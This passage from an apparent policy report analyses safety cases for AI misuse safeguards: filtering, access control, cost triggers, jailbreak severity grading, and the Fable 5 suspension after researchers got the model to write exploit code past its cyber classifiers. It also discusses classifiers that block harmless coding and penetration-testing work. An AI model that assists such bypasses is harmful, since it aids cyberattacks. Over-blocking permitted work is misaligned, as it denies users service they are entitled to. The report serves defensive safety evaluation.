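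Filtering is more convincing for a hosted model, because users can't train it unless the developer sells a fine-tuning service. They can still supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. This may add little danger, since a person who has the passage can read it too, but a novice may need help to understand it. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage here for hosted models, since a developer could restrict a database of sensitive material to trusted users.

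The models in all three studies are much smaller than frontier models. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute still considered it unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in practice.

### Restricting access to verified users

Some people have good reasons to use a dangerous capability. Clymer and colleagues mention university virologists. A developer could identify them, give them access, and ban any who break the rules. Everyone else would get an assistant without the capability.

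In the worked example, suppose that one attacker in ten gets verified, that the safeguards don't slow these people down at all, and that the other nine get no help. The assistant then adds about 0.5 successes a year, which is below the limit. It would reach the limit if 12% of attackers got verified. Below that share, the case needs an estimate of what it costs to pass as a virologist or take over a real one's account, rather than of what a jailbreak costs. A developer has to put that estimate through the same tests.

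The arrangement works only if the model ordinary users get actually lacks the capability. Training a separate model for each group would achieve this, but it would be very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead add small modules to a single model and train each module on one sensitive subject. The operator switches off the modules that a user has no permission for. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a model with a module switched off performed much like one trained without the data for that subject, and one training run replaced five.

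The separation isn't perfect. In a small experiment with children's stories, the model without the relevant module was as good at one removed topic as an ordinary model trained with 61% of the computation. Filtering did no better, at 65%, presumably because stories on different topics have so much in common. Dangerous subjects also overlap with harmless ones. Roland and colleagues tested the method against an attacker with about a six-hundredth of the training text that O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the capability. A thief who steals the whole model also gets the modules, so the method adds nothing to the case for the security of the weights.

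### Making a successful attack less harmful

A developer can also accept that some attacks will succeed and argue that they will do less damage, for instance by pointing to hardened infrastructure. The AI Security Institute mentions the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, as an example of work on such hardening.

If resilience halves the damage of each success, the break-even evasion time in the worked example falls from 56 days to 39. The case then barely holds without the bans, with the equivalent of 0.59 added successes. Resilience is the only repair that also helps against stolen weights and other companies' models, and no jailbreak can undo it.

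Its weakness is that the developer doesn't control it. Hospitals, utilities and software companies have to do the work, each kind of harm needs different measures, and experts have to guess how much the measures reduce the damage. A reviewer should also check that the author doesn't count improvements that would have happened without the new model.

Resilience also takes time to build, and the adaptation buffer that safeguards provide has to last until defenders are ready. Until then, the safety case still depends on attacks being expensive. If defenders need a year and the safeguards will hold for five months, neither safeguards nor resilience will protect anyone for the remaining seven months. The release of a comparable open-weight model could end the buffer even sooner.

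### Claiming less

The easiest repair is to change the claim. If the time needed for evasion halves every six months, a case that starts at 100 days can support a claim about the next three months but not about the coming year. At the end of those three months, evasion will take 71 days, which allows 0.30 added successes. The author can also narrow the claim's scope, for example to vetted customers or to a version of the assistant that can't run programs.

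According to Barrett and colleagues, a developer can either claim, with little confidence, that the system adds no risk, or claim, with more confidence, that the risk stays below a stated figure. The second claim is usually more useful to whoever decides whether to release the system, because they can compare the figure with the benefits of release.

Narrowing the claim doesn't reduce the danger, however. If the author drops experts from a case because the safeguards don't stop them, they can still use the system, so somebody has to write another case about them or openly accept the risk. Readers may also take a narrow claim for a broad one. In their checklist, Barrett and colleagues warn about terms that change meaning between the top of an argument and the bottom, and give "uplift" as an example. If the evidence concerns only novices during the first three months, a summary for the board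 that says the assistant gives attackers no meaningful uplift should include those limits.

### How pessimistic the assumptions should be

All these tests require somebody to choose numbers, and people disagree about how pessimistic those numbers should be. The argument for pessimism is that mistakes are likely and don't cancel out, because most of the simplifications in the uplift model understate the risk and red teams are smaller than the public. Wrongly delaying a release also loses the developer some revenue and its customers some useful work, whereas large-scale harm may be irreversible.

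The worked example shows how too much pessimism could lead to the "crying wolf" that Clymer and colleagues warn about. On the best estimates, evasion takes 100 days and the assistant adds no successful attacks. A cautious developer might halve the evasion time, double the attackers' mean patience, and double the number of attempts both with and without the assistant. Each choice is defensible, but together they give 3.5 added successes a year, almost six times the limit. The developer can't tell from this figure whether its model is dangerous or its assumptions are extreme. If every release fails such a test and nothing bad happens, managers will learn to ignore the test.

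Developers can make some pessimistic assumptions simply because they make a test easier to run. Clymer and colleagues compare three ways of scoring a red team. In the most realistic, testers don't know the correct answers and lose points for submitting wrong ones, much as a real attacker would lose time by acting on bad information. But testers who take part for months eventually learn the answers. A developer can therefore drop the penalty, as Clymer and colleagues do in their main example, or go further and tell testers the answers at the start. Each of these changes makes the attack look easier than it is.

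Other assumptions are pessimistic because research is missing. In the main example, testers can begin with whichever requests are easiest. If the developer paid experts to work out the order in which a novice would need the answers, it could require testers to follow that order and get a less pessimistic result without taking any more risk. Most of the dispute seems best viewed this way. A developer that finds a pessimistic assumption too restrictive can pay for the evidence that would replace it.

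To identify that assumption, the developer should first report the best estimate next to the pessimistic one, then change the inputs one at a time. In the worked example, doubling the attackers' patience or their number makes no difference by itself, because at 100 days of evasion the assistant saves them no time. Halving the evasion time alone makes the case fail, with 0.79 added successes. This developer should spend its money on a second red team before commissioning another survey of experts about how long attackers persist.

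## Watching the cost after release and acting when it falls

A safety case that passes these tests before release can become false afterwards, because attack costs keep changing. The developer has to notice a fall while there is still time to respond, which means measuring the cost repeatedly and deciding beforehand which result will require action.

### Three policies for the life of the model

Clymer and colleagues bind their hypothetical developer to three procedural policies:

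1. Before release, test the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. Release the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
2. Keep testing the safeguards for as long as the model is in use, and let testers spend months on a single search.
3. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, correct the deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

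The long searches in the second policy matter because a safeguard can withstand a short attack but fail under a longer one. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Clymer and colleagues also prefer continuous testing, because a developer who tests only occasionally has to extrapolate between tests, which is hard to do well. They suggest a bounty programme could serve as the continuous test if its rules match those of the original evaluation. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a new result reflects a weaker safeguard or an easier test.

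The third policy has to start from a forecast, and Clymer and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it does. In their summary, the month begins when the developer sees risk increasing towards the limit, but in the full safety case it begins when the developer finds risk above the limit, so the system may exceed the limit for a month. This hardly matters if evasion time falls slowly. In the last section's example, the attackers' expected successes equalled the allowance when evasion took 56 days. If evasion time halves every six months, it falls to 50 days during that month, and expected successes exceed the allowance by less than 0.01. If evasion time collapses suddenly, the developer has no forecast to act on, and attackers can use up the whole year's allowance within the month.

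### Setting the trigger

A trigger is the attack cost at which the developer starts to respond. It has to be higher than the threshold because the cost keeps falling while the developer works. If the cost halves every *h* months, the developer tests every *k* months, and a response takes *r* months, then

trigger = threshold × 2^((*k* + *r*)/*h*).

The formula includes *k* because the cost may drop below the trigger just after a test, and the developer won't find out until the next one. The table shows the trigger for a threshold of $10,000 and a response time of one month.

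| Time between tests | Cost halves every 6 months | Cost halves every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $11,500 | $13,300 |
| 1 month | $12,600 | $15,900 |
| 3 months | $15,900 | $25,200 |

The example register entry lists a measured cost of $15,000, a trigger of $12,000 and an expiry date three months away. If the developer doesn't test again until that date, the trigger should be at least $15,900. This is more than the measured cost, so the developer would have to start responding on the day of release. At the slower rate of decline, a trigger of $12,000 leaves 1.6 months for both the next test and the response. If the response takes one month, the developer would have to test about every 18 days. At the faster rate, the same trigger leaves only 24 days, which is less than the response takes.

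The expiry date also has to leave time to respond. In the register entry, the cost falls to the threshold after 3.5 months at the slower rate, so the entry should expire after 2.5 months, at the end of August instead of on 14 September.

Triggers of this kind give no warning of a sudden break, so the events that make the register entry expire early, such as the publication of a universal jailbreak, should also start the response.

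### What bounties and black markets reveal

An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of what an attack costs, but a change in the number of reports can be informative. Suppose a developer pays $15,000 for each universal jailbreak, and valid reports go from one a quarter to one a week. Either jailbreaks have become easier to find or more people are looking for them. Either is a reason to run a new test, because a real attacker is then likely to have a working jailbreak sooner.

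A jailbreak on sale is more direct evidence. If a working one sells for $400, evasion costs the buyer about $400, plus the effort of using it, no matter how long the red team needed. When the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example buys a jailbreak that a novice could have afforded, the cost assumption was false until the developer fixed the weakness, so the register should record the purchase.

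A falling price is harder to interpret. Sellers may have found more jailbreaks, which would mean the safeguard has become weaker. Or buyers may have lost interest because they can get the same help from an open-weight model, in which case the safeguard may be as strong as before but prevents less harm. Comparing prices for different models can help, because if only one company's jailbreaks have become cheaper, its safeguards have probably weakened.

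Outside testers provide another signal. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard, a list of attacks that a frontier model should withstand. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a model that meets the standard isn't necessarily secure, but one that fails is open to techniques that other developers already defend against. A developer should therefore act if its model fails, and treat a pass as only weak evidence of security. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's own search in July, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reported in August that a universal jailbreak had made the same model assist with cyberattacks.

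### Dynamic safety cases

These signals are useful only if they reach the people who maintain the safety case. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose software that partly automates updating the case. They borrow the method from makers of self-driving vehicles, who attach "safety performance indicators" to the claims in their safety cases. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a limit, and when a measurement crosses that limit, the developer has to review the claim and whatever depends on it. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the system on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks.

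In Clymer and colleagues' claim tree, a developer could link the black-market price of a verified account to C2.2.2, the claim that the estimate of time lost to account bans is conservative. If the price fell from $50 to $5, the software would flag C2.2.2 and every claim above it. Without this link, the person who notices that accounts have become cheap may never learn that a safety case depends on their price.

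However, the software can't flag a claim that has no measurement attached. Some cost assumptions, such as the assumption that novices work alone, are also hard to measure. Cârlan and colleagues say that getting the original argument right still matters most, and dynamic updating doesn't improve a bad argument.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a leading model three days after its release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account.

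Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block potentially harmful requests about cybersecurity. In the month before release, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards.

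Researchers at Amazon found a way around them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls to both models on 12 June, which required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

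On 26 June, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

The government acted quickly on the report, treating the bypass as sufficient reason to restrict the model before anyone had established how serious it was. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

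These tests are not conclusive. Anthropic had a strong interest in the result, and finding a known vulnerability is easier than finding a new one, so a reviewer should ask how much the weaker models were told. The sample may also have been small. If Amazon's report covered ten vulnerabilities and weaker models could find all ten, those models could still be incapable of up to 26% of what the technique unlocks, at 95% confidence. However, Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

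There is also a good argument for acting before the evidence has been reviewed. Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to review it. If the jailbreak had been universal and the model had stayed available, attackers could have used it throughout that time. But the order was a blunt measure, since it also took the models away from defenders.

### A cheap bypass without cheaper harm

If Anthropic's tests are right, this part of the safeguard had become easy to defeat, but finding those vulnerabilities had not become any easier, because an attacker could already have used a weaker model. Premise 2 of the numbered argument, that defeating the safeguard costs at least *c*, was therefore false for these requests, but the conclusion that the system doesn't add the harm could still be true.

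As with substitute models, a safety case still holds after such an event only if its top claim is about uplift. An uplift claim is closer to what matters than a promise that Fable 5 will never find vulnerabilities for unauthorised users, but it is harder to test because a reviewer has to track what every other available model can do.

Anthropic draws the boundary of its safeguards in a similar way. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding a vulnerability only if other widely available models can't easily find it. The correct boundary therefore moves whenever another company releases a better model. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. It thinks the jailbreaks reported by the end of June reached only this margin or some ambiguous requests just beyond it.

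Few experts expect any developer to block every jailbreak. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes jailbreaks as a class of problem "that will never be fully solved", much like software vulnerabilities. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Microsoft advises companies to assume that attackers can manipulate their models and to limit what the models can access. FAR.AI says developers could use existing engineering to prevent the simple attacks it found. These views are compatible, since a developer can stop known attacks without stopping all of them. But a government that withdrew a model after any successful jailbreak would eventually have to withdraw every capable model.

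### Grading a reported bypass

Whoever receives a report therefore has to decide how serious it is. At the time of the suspension, developers and governments had no agreed severity scale. Anthropic published a draft scale soon afterwards (reported on 3 July in Mitchell (2026), *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Both scales cover only cybersecurity and use nearly the same four questions.

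| Question | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond existing tools? | Capability gain: 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | Capability gain: 0 for no improvement, 3 for roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth: 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | Capability scope: 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
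| How much work does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization: higher if the user needs less skill with language models | Ease of deployment: 0 if an expert has to steer the model, 3 if a novice can run an automated attack |
| How easily can attackers get the technique? | Discoverability: 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full score if it is public | Ease of discovery: 0 if it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |

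Anthropic adds the scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a fix is unlikely soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another that hasn't been fixed.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger by a similar factor, because adding points then amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. Anthropic intends roughly this, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The special treatment of zero also fits, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no extra harm however many people use it.

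The Forum also adds its scores together, and Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through ordinary security practices. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software. It became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. The rating therefore drops to CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing.

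A grade therefore needs a date, as a cost assumption does, and it can rise as well as fall. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score the day somebody posts it online.

The moving baseline lets companies use each other's weak security to justify their own. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models that are all easy to jailbreak. A jailbreak for any one model adds nothing to what attackers can do with the other four, so each company can grade its own jailbreaks zero and leave them unfixed. If all five do this, attackers keep the capability. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes a related point, that overall security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models within attackers' reach. One remedy would be to publish a second grade that leaves other companies' jailbroken models out of the baseline.

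The owner of the assumption register can also use the grades in a report to decide which entry to check. A high score for discovery or deployment is a reason to doubt the estimated evasion cost, while a high score for capability gain is a reason to check the uplift estimate. If a jailbreak scores high on all of these, the owner shouldn't wait for the next scheduled test.

### Patching, restricting and withdrawing

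The least disruptive response is usually a patch. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't cover variations on the technique, and the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Wrongly blocking requests can be expensive. Suppose users send ten million coding requests a day and a new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of them. If each of those 10,000 blocks wastes five minutes of a user's time, users lose 833 hours a day, worth about $125,000 at $150 an hour. Anthropic reduces the loss by passing blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, but that model was among those that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop such requests, the patch mainly improves Fable 5's record and does less to protect software.

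A developer can instead restrict access, for example to verified customers or to less sensitive tasks. Legitimate users outside the permitted group lose the service, and those inside it have to prove who they are. Developers have to prepare this option in advance, as the Fable 5 case shows. The export controls required Anthropic to exclude only foreign nationals, but it had no way to identify them, so it had to exclude everybody. Anthropic also blocks professional security work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Better identity checks would therefore also reduce how much legitimate work the safeguards block in ordinary times.

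Withdrawing a hosted model stops every attack on it, including unreported ones. It is also the most disruptive response, because all users lose the model and some may move to one with weaker safeguards. Attackers keep the answers they already have under all three responses.

| Response | What it stops | Main cost | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The reported technique and perhaps close variations | More blocked harmless requests | Staff who can retrain and test the classifiers |
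| Restrict | Attackers outside the permitted group | Lost service for legitimate outsiders, identity checks for the rest | A working way to tell the groups apart |
| Withdraw | All further use of the hosted model | Lost service for everyone | Authority to shut the model down |

After a universal jailbreak, a developer that spends two weeks grading the report and two more on a patch may already have used up the year's allowance. It needs a way to reduce the risk in the meantime, and the best response may change as it learns more. It could temporarily widen the classifiers' safety margin, which would block more harmless requests but leave the model available for most work. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, which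 shortens the time before grading begins, though confirming the severity may still take days.

Other barriers can also limit the damage while one is being fixed. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it no longer relies only on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment).

### Why released weights are different

None of these responses works once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can release a patched version, but attackers can keep using the old one. The developer also can't withdraw or restrict access to copies on other people's machines. Companies that host the model for customers can add their own classifiers, but these don't affect an attacker who runs a private copy.

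Open-weight models also tend to start with weaker safeguards. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. An attacker who retrains the open-weight model to remove its refusals can expect even more prohibited answers.

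The cost assumption has to hold for a hosted model only until the developer can test again and respond, but for published weights it has to hold for as long as the model is useful to attackers. Suppose attackers would spend up to $30,000 and the cost of an attack halves every six months. If the developer tests a hosted model every three months and takes one month to respond, an attack has to cost at least $48,000 at each test. If published weights stay useful for three years, an attack has to cost at least $1.9 million on the day of release. If there is also a 2% chance of a sudden break each month, the chance of getting through those three years without one is only 48%.

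An open-weight model's useful life to attackers may be shorter, because newer open-weight models arrive within months. But a newer model replaces the old one for attackers only if it is at least as good for their purpose and no harder to misuse. If the newer model's developers have removed the dangerous capability, attackers will keep using the old model.

A developer can offer the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. This gives outsiders time to find weaknesses while the developer can still repair them or decide to keep the weights private. But a year without a successful attack is weak evidence about the next three years, and a hosted service without fine-tuning doesn't test attacks that retrain the model. So before publishing the weights, the developer has to give them to its red team and measure the cost of restoring whatever capability is missing according to the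 safety case.
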